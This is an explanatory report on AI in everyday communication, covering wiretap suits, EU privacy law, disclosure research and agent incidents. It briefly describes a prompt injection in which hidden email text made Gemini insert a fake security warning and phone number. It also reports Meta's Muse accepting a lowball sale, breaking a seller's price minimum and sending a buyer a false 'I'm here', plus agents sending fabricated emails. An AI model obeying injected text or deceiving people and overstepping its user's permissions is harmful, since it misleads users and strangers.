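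In the call-centre case the argument has since moved on to consent. MLex's summaries of the 2026 filings don't name Ambriz, but the filings concern the same Google product and some of the same companies. In June, Google asked the court to dismiss the third amended complaint (MLex, *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails*, 2026). It said the businesses had told callers, as Google requires, that outside companies helped to record and handle the calls. The plaintiffs replied in August that Google could not derive consent from other companies' policies (MLex, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say*, 2026). The latest step recorded in MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) is Google's reply of 10 September, so the motion appears to be awaiting a decision.

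What a caller agrees to depends on the wording of the recording notice. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe a suit in which a woman rang a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call "will be recorded". She says the notice didn't mention SoundHound, the AI company that took her order and card details, or its use of calls to improve its models. Someone who agrees to be recorded by a restaurant has not obviously agreed to let a second company use the recording for its own purposes.

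### Brewer and the note-taker

Justin Brewer's position is the closest to Ana's in these cases. He had no account with Otter.ai, a transcription service, but another person on a call did, and Otter's bot recorded them both. Brewer sued in August 2025, and the court later combined his case with three others. O'Connell notes in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that Otter's terms tell account holders to make sure they have the necessary permissions, which leaves them to get the other people's consent.

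Otter argued that its bot merely worked for the host of the meeting, but on 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims to continue. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that she found the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including developing its models. Otter could therefore count as an eavesdropper under California law. Lee could rely on this alleged use, not just on Otter's capability to use the conversations. The federal wiretap claim also survived, because she found it plausible that the exception for crimes and torts applied.

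The judge was stricter about other claims. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. According to O'Connell, the invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, not for those who had only called their conversations "sensitive".

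Lee had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and decided only that the plaintiffs could try to prove them. O'Connell, who advises wealth managers, writes as though Lee had already found that a note-taker can be liable. Still, the possible damages are high enough to worry a company with millions of recordings. O'Connell puts them at up to $5,000 per violation under California's law, and at the greater of $10,000 per violation or $100 per day under the federal one.

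Otter's bot at least appears in the list of participants. Granola's note-taker captures sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, and *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) quotes the company's website as saying, "Other people in the room won't know it's there." A woman who had been in a meeting with a Granola user sued in July 2026. Granola offers chat messages and video watermarks that alert the others, but the complaint describes these as optional, so the people on the call depend on the user to turn them on. Because Granola advertises that other people won't know its note-taker is there, it will find it hard to argue that they tacitly agreed to it.

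### Gemini in Gmail

*Thele v. Google*, filed in November 2025, is about the kind of software the landlord uses. Thomas Thele says that Google turned on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet without telling him. In the complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), he accuses Google of exploiting "literally every email and attachment sent and received" in users' accounts. Google has said that it does not use data from Gmail and its other Workspace services to train outside models without permission, according to California Insider's *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool*.

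Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026. Wise gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). Wen, whose law firm defends companies in such suits, explains that the plaintiffs had listed sensitive information that Gemini "could have" accessed but had not identified anything it had accessed, so they had shown no concrete injury. Wise also refused to consider an order against Google because the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by switching the feature off.

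This ruling is consistent with the one for Ambriz because the gap in the evidence was different. Ambriz alleged that Google had processed his call, and the dispute was over what it could do with the data next, whereas Thele had not shown that Gemini had done anything with any particular email. MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that the plaintiffs had filed an amended complaint. The case was still pending in late October, when Bleicher and Landis wrote about it.

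Even if Thele wins, people like Ana may gain little. The proposed class, as quoted in National Law Review, consists of Google account holders in the United States whose communications Gemini tracked after Google turned on the feature. It doesn't include people who write to them from another service. If Ana sued separately, Wise's reason for refusing an order would not apply, since she cannot change a setting in her landlord's account. But she would find it even harder than Thele did to show what Gemini had done with her email, because she has no access to her landlord's mailbox.

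### Europe

Article 5(1) of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone except the users from tapping, storing or otherwise intercepting communications "without the consent of the users concerned". The plural "users" suggests that both Ana and her landlord would have to agree. The ban clearly applied to webmail only from December 2020, when new telecoms legislation widened the definition of a communications service. The EU then passed a temporary exception so that webmail companies could keep scanning for child abuse material, which shows that legislators took the ban to cover automated scanning.

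Spam and virus filters have a firmer legal basis, because the directive also requires providers to keep their services secure. Whether other filters are allowed may again depend on when they run. According to one of the directive's recitals, the transmission of an email is complete once the addressee collects it. A summary that appears when the landlord opens the thread could therefore fall outside Article 5(1), though the recital was written for traffic data and is weak support for such a large exception.

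The EU's data protection authorities proposed a sensible compromise in 2017, in comments on a draft regulation meant to replace the directive. A person should be able to use search tools, translation or a virtual assistant on their own messages without the consent of everyone who had written to them, but the provider should not use the data for anything else. This would have given the landlord his summary and protected Ana from the uses she has most reason to fear. The European Commission gave up on the regulation in 2025, so the old directive still applies.

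The General Data Protection Regulation covers Ana's email too, because it contains information about her. The regulation has a *household exemption* for people who process data for a purely personal activity, and private correspondence is a standard example. A niece who has her aunt's emails summarised is exempt. Ana's landlord probably isn't, since he is writing about a flat he rents out. The exemption never covers the company that supplies the tool, so Google has to justify the processing even when the niece does not.

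The landlord's consent does not cover information about Ana, because the regulation requires consent from the person the data concern. The more likely legal ground is *legitimate interests*, which lets a company process data without permission if its reasons, or someone else's, outweigh the effect on the person. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, gave a similar answer in 2020 about apps that analyse people's bank accounts. These apps also process the data of anyone who has sent the user money, whom the board calls a "silent party". The board accepted that legitimate interests could justify this but objected to using the silent party's data for other purposes. If Ana had mentioned an illness, legitimate interests alone would not be enough, because health data need a further justification.

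These rules are harder to apply to agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority for the EU's own institutions, describes agents as systems that pursue goals with limited human interaction (cited in Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, matches common kinds of agents to the laws that apply to them. An agent that looks for sales leads and writes to strangers, for instance, falls under both the GDPR's rules on profiling and the ePrivacy Directive. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use agents.

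Holding them responsible requires records, which creates a privacy problem for the people recorded. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop where thirty experts discussed this. Explaining an agent's mistake requires logs detailed enough to reconstruct what it did, but such logs can become a form of surveillance. If the landlord's agent quotes Ana the wrong rent, she will want a full log of the evening, but that log is also another copy of her family's circumstances, kept even if nothing goes wrong. Jenkins and colleagues suggest restricting who can open such logs and deleting routine ones sooner.

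### Errors that the sender cannot see

Privacy law would not help Ana with what happened to her first email. The one-line summary her landlord read was accurate, but it left out the son's school, her best hope of persuading him.

Summaries can also be false. In December 2024, Apple's iPhone software generated a summary of BBC news alerts that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of an American insurance company, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and after further mistakes Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. The software also misrepresented private messages. An American posted a screenshot of a summary saying his mother had attempted suicide but recovered, when she had texted him that a hike had almost killed her.

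Apple generated these summaries on the phone itself. The company didn't need a copy of the mother's message, so none of the wiretapping arguments would have helped her, yet the software showed her son something dreadful under her name. Processing messages on the phone can solve most of the privacy problem, but it doesn't make the summaries more reliable.

Such a mistake is also hard for the sender to correct. Readers sent the BBC screenshots, and the BBC was prominent enough to make Apple respond. Ana can't see the summary or her place in the list, and if the landlord doesn't answer, she can't tell whether he turned her down or never read the email. Spam filters also make mistakes. People know to check the spam folder when something is missing, but someone who has read a wrong summary believes he has read the message.

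Ranking mistakes are even harder to notice. Gmail's AI Inbox favours the user's regular correspondents, which is usually reasonable. But this puts a stranger, or a tenant who has never complained before, at a disadvantage, and they may be the people with something new to say. It would be hard to call this a violation of their rights, since no one is entitled to the top of someone else's inbox.

### What filtering is for

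Email would barely work without filters. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If filtering required every sender's consent, spammers could refuse, and honest senders' messages would get lost among the spam.

Language models strengthen this case, because a fraudster can avoid suspicious words and links and tell a convincing story instead. To recognise the story as a fraud, software has to process what the message means. Google offers a feature on its Pixel phones that listens to calls for the patterns of a scam, such as a supposed bank employee who urgently wants a transfer. It runs on the phone, stores no recording and is off by default. When it is on, it beeps to let the other person know. An honest caller loses very little, and the user benefits if the beep makes a fraudster hang up.

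The assistants can also give fraudsters a new way to deceive people. In 2025 a security researcher showed that invisible text in an email could make Gemini add a false security warning and a phone number to its summary. A user who would have ignored the same warning in a stranger's email might well trust it when it seems to come from Google.

The defence of spam filters only partly applies to summaries. Blocking fraud protects people who never agreed to the filter, including most senders, whereas a summary mainly saves the recipient time. That still matters a lot to someone who gets two hundred emails a day or finds reading difficult. It gives the landlord a reasonable case for using the tool without asking Ana, but it doesn't justify the provider using her email for anything else.

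## Should people be told that a reply was drafted by AI?

AI can do anything from a little to nearly all of the work of writing a message, and it did much of the work on the reply about Ana's rent. At the least, a phone completes the word "tomorrow". AI does more when a user taps a ready-made answer such as "Sounds good!", or writes a message and has software translate it or soften its tone. A user can also type a few notes and have a drafting assistant turn them into paragraphs. At the most, the assistant writes a full reply before the user has thought of one, and the user glances at it and presses "send".

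When Ana opens such a reply, she assumes that her landlord has decided to refuse, that he knows what she wrote to him, and that he meant the kind sentence about her working hours. All of this remains true if AI only autocompleted or polished his writing, although polishing may lead her to overestimate how well he writes. If AI drafted the whole reply and he only glanced at it before sending, she can still be right about the refusal, provided he noticed that the draft refused her request. But perhaps nobody felt the sympathy it expressed. The summary he read of her message mentioned only "reduced income", so he may have first learned about her hours from the draft.

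The share of machine-written words therefore doesn't determine whether Ana is misled. Suppose he had told the assistant, "Say no, but tell her I'm sorry about her hours, I've been through that myself." Even if a model then wrote every word of the letter, Ana's impression of him would be roughly right. It would be wrong if he had typed the refusal himself and then tapped a suggested "So sorry to hear that!" without thinking.

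### Can readers tell?

Experiments suggest that recipients don't recognise machine-written text well enough to look after themselves. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings, some written by real users and others by language models. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52 percent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Neither paying them for correct answers nor telling them after each answer whether they were right made a real difference.

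The participants tended to make the same mistakes. They took first-person writing and family stories as signs of a human author, though neither was a reliable clue. They also tended to attribute grammatical errors to AI, though people had made more of them. The researchers then selected AI-written profiles that fitted these expectations of human writing. Participants judged 65.7 percent of those to be human-written, compared with 51.7 percent of the profiles people had written.

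The models in that study are long obsolete. Their text was more repetitive than human writing, and a reader who relied only on valid clues could have reached about 59 percent accuracy. Newer models presumably leave fewer clues. A later experiment found little sign that readers had grown more suspicious.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you message, an application to be their nanny, a cover letter for an office job or feedback on a marketing project, all generated by ChatGPT. The researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, another that Alex had sent a chatbot's text unchanged, and a third that either was possible. They told a fourth group nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence.

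Participants who heard nothing about AI rated Alex about as highly as those who believed Alex had written the email (d = 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Mentioning the possibility of AI lowered the ratings by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.51).

Zhu and Molnar used these ratings to estimate how likely readers thought it was that AI had been used. They assumed that a reader who is unsure who wrote an email forms an average of the impressions they would have in the two known cases, weighted by how probable each case seems. The standardised scores were 0.39 when Alex had written the email, −0.94 when the chatbot had, and 0.13 when either could have written it. The last score lies about a fifth of the way from the human score to the AI score, which implies that readers put the chance of AI authorship at about 19 percent. Yet 46 percent of the same participants had used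 a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

Despite this contrast, 19 percent may be a reasonable guess for any single email, because someone who used a chatbot for one message in a fortnight wrote the rest unaided. The more telling result is that people made no allowance for AI at all until someone mentioned it.

### What it costs the sender

The best evidence from live conversations is older and concerns simpler tools. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue in a messaging app that offered some of them Google's smart replies. These short suggestions made up 14.3 percent of the messages. The more participants suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative they found that partner and the less close they felt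 to them.

These suspicions were often wrong, correlating with actual use at only 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match. The app had given out the suggestions at random without telling the other person, so the researchers could also estimate the effect of actual use, which was positive. Partners who used more smart replies came across as more cooperative and closer, and the people they were talking to began to write more positively too. Suspicion may not have caused the bad ratings, since someone who finds a partner cold might decide that a machine is involved.

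Smart replies were mostly cheerful stock phrases, and the researchers excluded pairs who mainly clicked on suggestions, so the study provides little evidence about whole letters. In Zhu and Molnar's study of whole letters, readers who knew that Alex had sent a chatbot's text unchanged rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower than readers who believed Alex had written it. This is about twice the 0.8 that researchers commonly call a large effect.

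*AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean overview of this research, describes two later experiments on apologies and thanks by Cao and Li, which appeared in October 2026. The participants, mostly Chinese students, played a teacher receiving an apology (546 people) or a letter of thanks (561 people). A hint that AI had been involved made the message seem less sincere, and a clear hint had a larger effect than a vague one. The hints accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in sincerity ratings for apologies and 9 percent for thanks, which is a medium to large effect.

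Cao and Li also showed some participants a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation. These participants became more suspicious of a later message that showed no sign of AI, and rated it as less sincere. If this also happens outside role-play, people who write their own apologies will seem less sincere because others use AI to write theirs.

People seem to be more forgiving of AI use in work email. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins gave 547 people a message in favour of remote work, as either an email to colleagues or a social media post. They then said that its sender, "JT", had written it alone, used AI to refine it, or left it entirely to AI without oversight. Average trust in JT, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows.

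| Who wrote it | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

In the email, the small gap between JT alone and JT with help was not statistically significant. Colleagues apparently don't mind help with the wording as long as someone has checked the message. Ana's landlord, who changed one word, falls between the last two rows.

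The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which, according to Lee, covers 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people in total. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less after a similar disclosure. People who like technology lost less trust, but they still lost some. These cases involve judgement or paid creative work, so the percentages may not hold for a tenant's email.

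Some research finds no penalty. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found what its title states, before most of the larger studies appeared. Lee also mentions a review of research on news articles. The ten studies in it that isolated the effect of disclosure did not consistently find a loss of trust. Readers of a news article mainly want information, whereas someone receiving an apology wants to know how the other person feels.

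The most plausible explanation is that people care about effort. Scott Claessens, a researcher at the University of Bristol, told the Associated Press that people want effort in their relationships because it shows the other person is invested in them (ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026)). This fits a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher, in which AI-written apologies seemed less authentic and earned less forgiveness, but limited help with translation or grammar did little harm. It would also explain an earlier finding, cited by Sahebi and colleagues, that the more help writers get, even from a human, the less readers regard them as the text's author or as responsible for it.

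### What Koko told its users

Koko is a mental health service that passes messages between people who want emotional support and anonymous volunteers. In October 2022 it gave the volunteers a drafting assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model. A volunteer could ask for a reply and then edit, send or reject it.

Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described the results on Twitter the following January. About 4,000 people had received support this way, in some 30,000 messages. They rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and response times halved. Koko had withdrawn the feature anyway. "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work," he wrote, according to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023).

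Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Edwards pointed out in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko had promised "real people who truly get you" in its introduction on the chat platform Discord. Luke Stark, who studies information and media at Western University in Canada, told Vice that deceiving potentially vulnerable people in research should always raise concern. The linguist Emily Bender asked who would be accountable if the AI made harmful suggestions, and whether Koko was leaving that responsibility to the volunteers.

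Morris told Gizmodo, in *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that his tweet had been misunderstood. He said the "people" in it were himself and his team, who had found the messages sterile. Users had learned about the bot when they joined, and each AI-assisted message carried the line "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He argued that the experiment was exempt from informed consent because Koko collected no identifying information and had no plans to publish a study. No ethics board reviewed the experiment. Edwards at first reported that American law required either informed consent or a waiver from an ethics board, then corrected the article because the rule he had cited covers only federal research projects.

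If Morris's account is right, Koko disclosed the AI but didn't ask the recipients' permission. He said they could decide whether to read a message, which is a poor choice to offer someone who has just asked for help. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* quotes him as calling the feature "opt-in", but that seems to describe the volunteers, who chose whether to use GPT-3, and not the recipients.

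The label may not have made the AI's role clear to recipients either. A Koko bot already asked users about their problems and passed on their messages, so someone in distress who saw "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" could easily have thought the usual bot had only delivered a volunteer's words. A label like "AI may have written some or all of this reply" would have been harder to misread.

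Koko is also weaker evidence about recipients' feelings than the first tweet suggested. If only the team was disappointed, the case doesn't show that any recipient felt let down, and the people who gave the good ratings could see the label. Lee describes more informative research from the Hebrew University, where more than 6,000 people took part in nine experiments. The researchers labelled identical sympathetic replies as written by either a person or AI, and participants found the replies more authentic when they believed a person had written them.

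### Why senders keep quiet

Schilke and Reimann found that senders who disclose AI use lose some trust, and those whom somebody else exposes lose the most. Senders who say nothing and are never found out lose none. Suppose a sender loses an amount of trust D by disclosing and a larger amount E by being exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below D/E. If exposure loses twice as much trust as disclosure, a sender who cares only about being trusted should stay silent unless the chance of being caught is above one half. That chance is usually small, because readers rarely recognise AI text.

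*Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which half of adults would not disclose work created mainly by AI, although they thought other people should. Participants in Sahebi and colleagues' study rated disclosure as important (5.40 out of 7) and did not expect a notice to lower their opinion of a text. But those who had read an AI-written message thought less of its sender.

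The wording of the questions partly explains that inconsistency. The general questions were about using AI to *help* write a text, and readers of work email hardly penalised senders for such help. What people say about disclosure conflicts most with how they respond to it when AI wrote the message alone, and the senders of those messages have the strongest reason not to disclose it.

A voluntary disclosure rule punishes honest senders, because people trust them less when they disclose using AI. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), warn that this penalty can encourage concealment and fall selectively on people who comply. Making disclosure mandatory doesn't obviously solve the problem. In their earlier experiments, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and rewording the disclosure didn't prevent the loss. A compulsory rule would put all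 senders in the same position if everyone obeyed it, but nobody can reliably check whether AI drafted a private email.

So far, familiarity with AI has not removed the penalty. The University of Arizona reports that even people who knew AI well and often used it trusted others less after a disclosure. In the Associated Press article, Danielle Hass of Kennesaw State University says that in her experiments on personal messages, people who had used AI before felt just as guilty about it as those who hadn't. The penalty might still fade as AI becomes ordinary, since people don't usually have to apologise for sending a shop-bought birthday card with a printed verse.

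### What the sender owes

The penalty for disclosing AI's involvement is not a good reason to hide it. A car buyer is entitled to hear about rust, even though mentioning it lowers the seller's price. If readers think less of a sender once they know AI drafted the message, the fact evidently matters to them. Some participants in Sahebi and colleagues' study made this argument, saying that disclosure lets readers judge a text without false assumptions about its author.

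But readers don't have a right to know something just because it matters to them. On Dougherty's account of consent, a feature that someone would merely dislike is not a deal-breaker, and few people would refuse to open an email because a model had drafted it. Some of the penalty may also be prejudice. A tenant who uses AI because she is writing in her third language shouldn't have to be thought lazy when she asks for a repair.

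A general duty would also produce uninformative notices. Tarre (2026), in *US adults question whether business emails are real*, reports a survey of 1,000 people by Exclaimer, a company with a commercial interest in business email. The survey found that 65 percent of American adults use AI in some part of their communications, most often to correct grammar and spelling or to sound more professional. If all of them added "written with AI", Ana couldn't tell whether AI had corrected a comma or written a whole letter that nobody had read. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that every message with autocorrection, translation or a smart reply needs a notice, and add that people largely ignore such notices.

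A specific notice would be more useful. "I wrote this in Polish and had it translated" tells the reader whose thoughts they are reading, and Glikson and Asscher's results suggest that it might do the sender little harm. But Schilke and Reimann could not prevent the loss of trust by rewording disclosures, which is a reason not to expect too much from a more specific notice.

A narrower duty would cover only messages meant to show personal attention, such as apologies, condolences, love letters and the kind of support that Koko's users wanted. Hiding AI's role misleads most in these messages, because the recipient takes them as a sign that somebody thought about her. Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, an arts and research group, told the Associated Press that people shouldn't use AI for their wedding vows if they wouldn't be comfortable telling their partner that it wrote them. This test works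 for vows but is unreliable elsewhere, since a person may be embarrassed to admit using a spelling checker or feel no shame about sending a condolence that AI wrote.

The narrower duty is hard to apply to a letter like the landlord's, which combines a business decision with a personal sentence about Ana's working hours. Ana mainly needs to know that the refusal to lower the rent is final and that he stands by it. A notice on the whole letter would correct the impression created by the personal sentence, but it would also cast doubt on the refusal, which is his own decision.

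Defenders of drafting assistants can answer that the human sender's responsibility for the message is enough, as it is when a manager signs a letter that a secretary wrote. EU guidelines also give human review some weight. This argument is convincing for anything the sender can make true by adopting it, such as the landlord's offer of a new boiler in a drafted email. But if the email also says he felt sorry, signing it doesn't make that true.

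Holding the sender responsible also protects the recipient only if the sender reads the draft. Some assistants draw on a user's other messages and files, so a landlord's draft could tell Ana which of her neighbours is behind with the rent. The landlord would be to blame, but that would not undo the leak. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, cite earlier research in which people with positive attitudes to AI failed to notice harmful leaks in an agent's drafts. In their own study, 169 participants judged whether it was acceptable to pass on private information in 60 everyday scenarios. They tolerated fewer identifying details when an AI agent shared the information than when a person did.

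The argument from responsibility is good enough for most business mail, as long as the sender reads what he sends and answers honestly if someone asks. It fails when the message is taken as evidence that the sender cares. In that case, he should say how he wrote it or, better, write that part himself. Ana's landlord doesn't need a notice at the bottom of his email, because he can either delete the kind sentence or read her letter to find out whether he means it.

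## What has happened when agents contacted people and businesses?

Ana's landlord can catch mistakes in a drafted reply if he reads it before sending it. An agent sends the message itself, so the recipient reads it first and the user may never read it. Companies have let software talk to strangers this way since 2018.

### A haircut for Lisa

At Google's developer conference in May 2018, the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a recording of its new booking system, Duplex, phoning a hair salon. The audience laughed and applauded. Duplex spoke in a woman's voice and never mentioned that it was a machine. It asked for an appointment for a client, said "mm-hmm" when the receptionist asked it to wait, and settled on ten o'clock because noon was taken.

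Google's engineers had added the hesitations to make the voice sound natural. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration horrifying, and other critics asked why a booking system needed to say "um" unless Google wanted it to pass for a person. A natural voice probably makes such calls go more smoothly, but that doesn't justify hiding that the caller is an AI.

Within days Google promised to build disclosure into the product. The next month it let reporters answer calls from a version that introduced itself as Google's automated booking service and said it was recording. If the person answering objected to the recording, a human operator would take over on an unrecorded line. This came closer to asking for consent than most of what followed, because a person could refuse the recording and still get the booking.

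The receptionist in the demonstration lost very little. She gained a customer, and she knew she wasn't talking to Lisa herself because the voice had mentioned a client. Her only mistake was thinking the assistant was human. Google wouldn't tell Axios which businesses it had called, so the outrage came from people who had watched the demonstration, and the staff who took the calls may not have minded.

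Google told The New York Times in 2019 that people in call centres, rather than the AI, began about a quarter of Duplex's calls. Constantin (2026) mentions in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that Meta has been testing human callers for Muse too.

### Google asks for a price

In July 2025, Google started making automated calls to American businesses to check prices. The calls open by disclosing that the caller is automated, as Google promised in 2018. The software then asks what a job would cost and when the business could do it, and may ask several competitors the same questions.

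A business can opt out through its Google listing only if someone has claimed the listing and found the setting. The receptionist who answers the phone often can't change it herself. She can hang up, but then the customer may go to a competitor who gave a price.

The only detailed figures come from Invoca (2025), which sells software for tracking and analysing phone calls and is a defendant in one of the Californian wiretapping suits. It counted the pricing calls its customers received from Google between July and November 2025. The calls covered trades such as car repair, hairdressing, plumbing, pest control and veterinary care. There were few until September, but the number rose by 162 percent in October and by another 324 percent in November, to about eleven times September's total. Even then, they made up less than 1 percent of calls to the businesses that could receive them.

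Businesses did not answer 26 percent of the calls, and 48 percent of the calls they answered produced no price. These averages imply that fewer than four in ten calls got the customer a quote.

Invoca's explanation for much of this is that plumbers and pest controllers often said they don't give estimates by phone and need to visit first. They would presumably say the same to a human caller, so their answers may not show resistance to machines, but Invoca published no comparable figures for human callers. Invoca also has an interest in making the calls seem urgent, since it advises businesses to track them and train their staff to handle them.

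Some of the businesses used their own AI system to answer the phone, so some calls had no person on either side. Invoca recommends leaving Google's calls out of marketing and callback campaigns, since a business might otherwise spend time pursuing an automated caller that will never become a customer.

The burden on any one business is small so far. But a customer who once had to ring five vets now fills in one request, and receptionists at all five still have to take a call from the agent.

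### The keyboard

Matt Robb makes videos and posts about consumer technology in Toronto. In late September 2026 he listed a small computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand goods, and let Muse deal with buyers for the day. He told the Associated Press that he went into it "like a guinea pig" (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*).

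EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes a seller who entered his building's address as the pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse reply to buyers without asking him each time. He assumed it would still check with him before it accepted an offer or invited anyone over. He first heard about a sale late that night, when Muse told him that it had agreed to one, at what he called a "lowball price", and that the buyer had already come and gone.

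A buyer made an offer for a keyboard, and the seller's account accepted it and gave him the address when he asked. None of the reports mentions any sign that AI was involved, and he had good reason to think he was talking to the seller, Robb. He drove for half an hour to collect the keyboard, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*.

According to Muse's own account, which Constantin describes from a screenshot Robb posted, the buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm. He messaged several times, but nobody came down. At 9:27 he received the reply "Yep I'm here!" He waited another eleven minutes, then left and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized to him, again from Robb's account, and offered to try another day. Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him.

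Robb's permission can't excuse the "I'm here" message. He was free to let software answer for him, but he couldn't waive the buyer's right not to be deceived. Muse called the message an auto-reply, and probably nobody meant to lie, but the buyer still waited longer because of it. Disclosure would have been useful even to a buyer who didn't mind talking to machines, because someone who knows that an AI arranged the sale might well ask to hear from the owner before driving half an hour.

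Meta and Robb disagreed about what he had allowed. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said on X that he was looking into the case, and that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse hadn't asked him about this sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026) noted at the time, in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, that the screenshots didn't establish whether Muse had overstepped a permission.

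By late October the two accounts had moved closer. Robb had reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes. Robb accepted that he had granted the permission but had understood it to cover answering questions about a keyboard, not sending a stranger to his building.

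They still disagree about what "Allow Always" permitted, and each may be right in his own terms. The setting did allow the reply. But as O'Neill says, people consent to an action as it is described to them, and "replies to Marketplace messages" doesn't obviously describe inviting someone to your home at nine in the evening. In *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, Arntz (2026) sees a general risk that agents may treat permission to reply as permission to arrange a meeting. Robb says Meta plans to make the prompt clearer.

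The price is a separate problem. The reports don't give the price for the keyboard or say whether Robb had set a minimum. He had set one for another item, and Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged that error when Grantham-Philips asked about it. A clearer permission prompt wouldn't have prevented the error, because Muse already had an instruction and didn't follow it.

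Robb and the buyer eventually made amends. Robb has disconnected Muse from most of his apps and says he might turn it back on once it improves. The buyer can't turn off the AI that sellers use, and the next seller he writes to may be using the same kind of software. Six months before the keyboard sale, Meta (2026) gave Marketplace sellers a way to answer buyers' questions with AI. People in the United States and Canada post more than 3.5 million listings a day on the site.

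### Letters from agents

The buyer had at least chosen to write to a seller. Other people have heard from agents without doing anything to invite it.

In the AI Village, an experiment run by AI Digest that anyone can watch, several language models each get a computer and an email account and work towards a common goal. In the autumn of 2025, some of them were trying to reduce global poverty, and later to promote a game. Over two weeks they wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The organisers reported that most of these emails contained errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so a good many charities never received the emails.

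That Christmas, the agents had a new goal of performing random acts of kindness. One of them, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, decided to thank Rob Pike, a programmer who helped create the Go language and the UTF-8 standard for encoding text. The software developer Simon Willison traced the agent's steps through the project's public records and found that it had got Pike's email address from the data attached to some of his published code. The email praised Pike's work and was signed with the model's name. It included a notice that he was dealing with an AI system and that its conversations are public by default.

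Pike responded with a furious post on the social network Bluesky about the damage he thinks the AI industry does to the planet and society, and its gall in having machines thank him for striving for simpler software. Nobody had deceived him, and a clearer label would only have told him sooner that the thanks came from an AI, which he would still have resented. Willison objected that no person had reviewed the message before it took up a stranger's time. The organisers then told their agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

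A fan letter is worth something because a person felt moved to write it. If a human admirer had found Pike's address and sent the same thanks, most people would call that kind. But here the instruction to be kind came from the organisers, who hadn't chosen Pike, so his reaction may have been more than temper. The email resembles the sympathetic sentence in the landlord's drafted reply, except that the email identified its author.

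In 2026, AI agents began writing to strangers about their own concerns. On 2 September, Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, published two such emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026). Both senders introduced themselves as AI agents with security findings.

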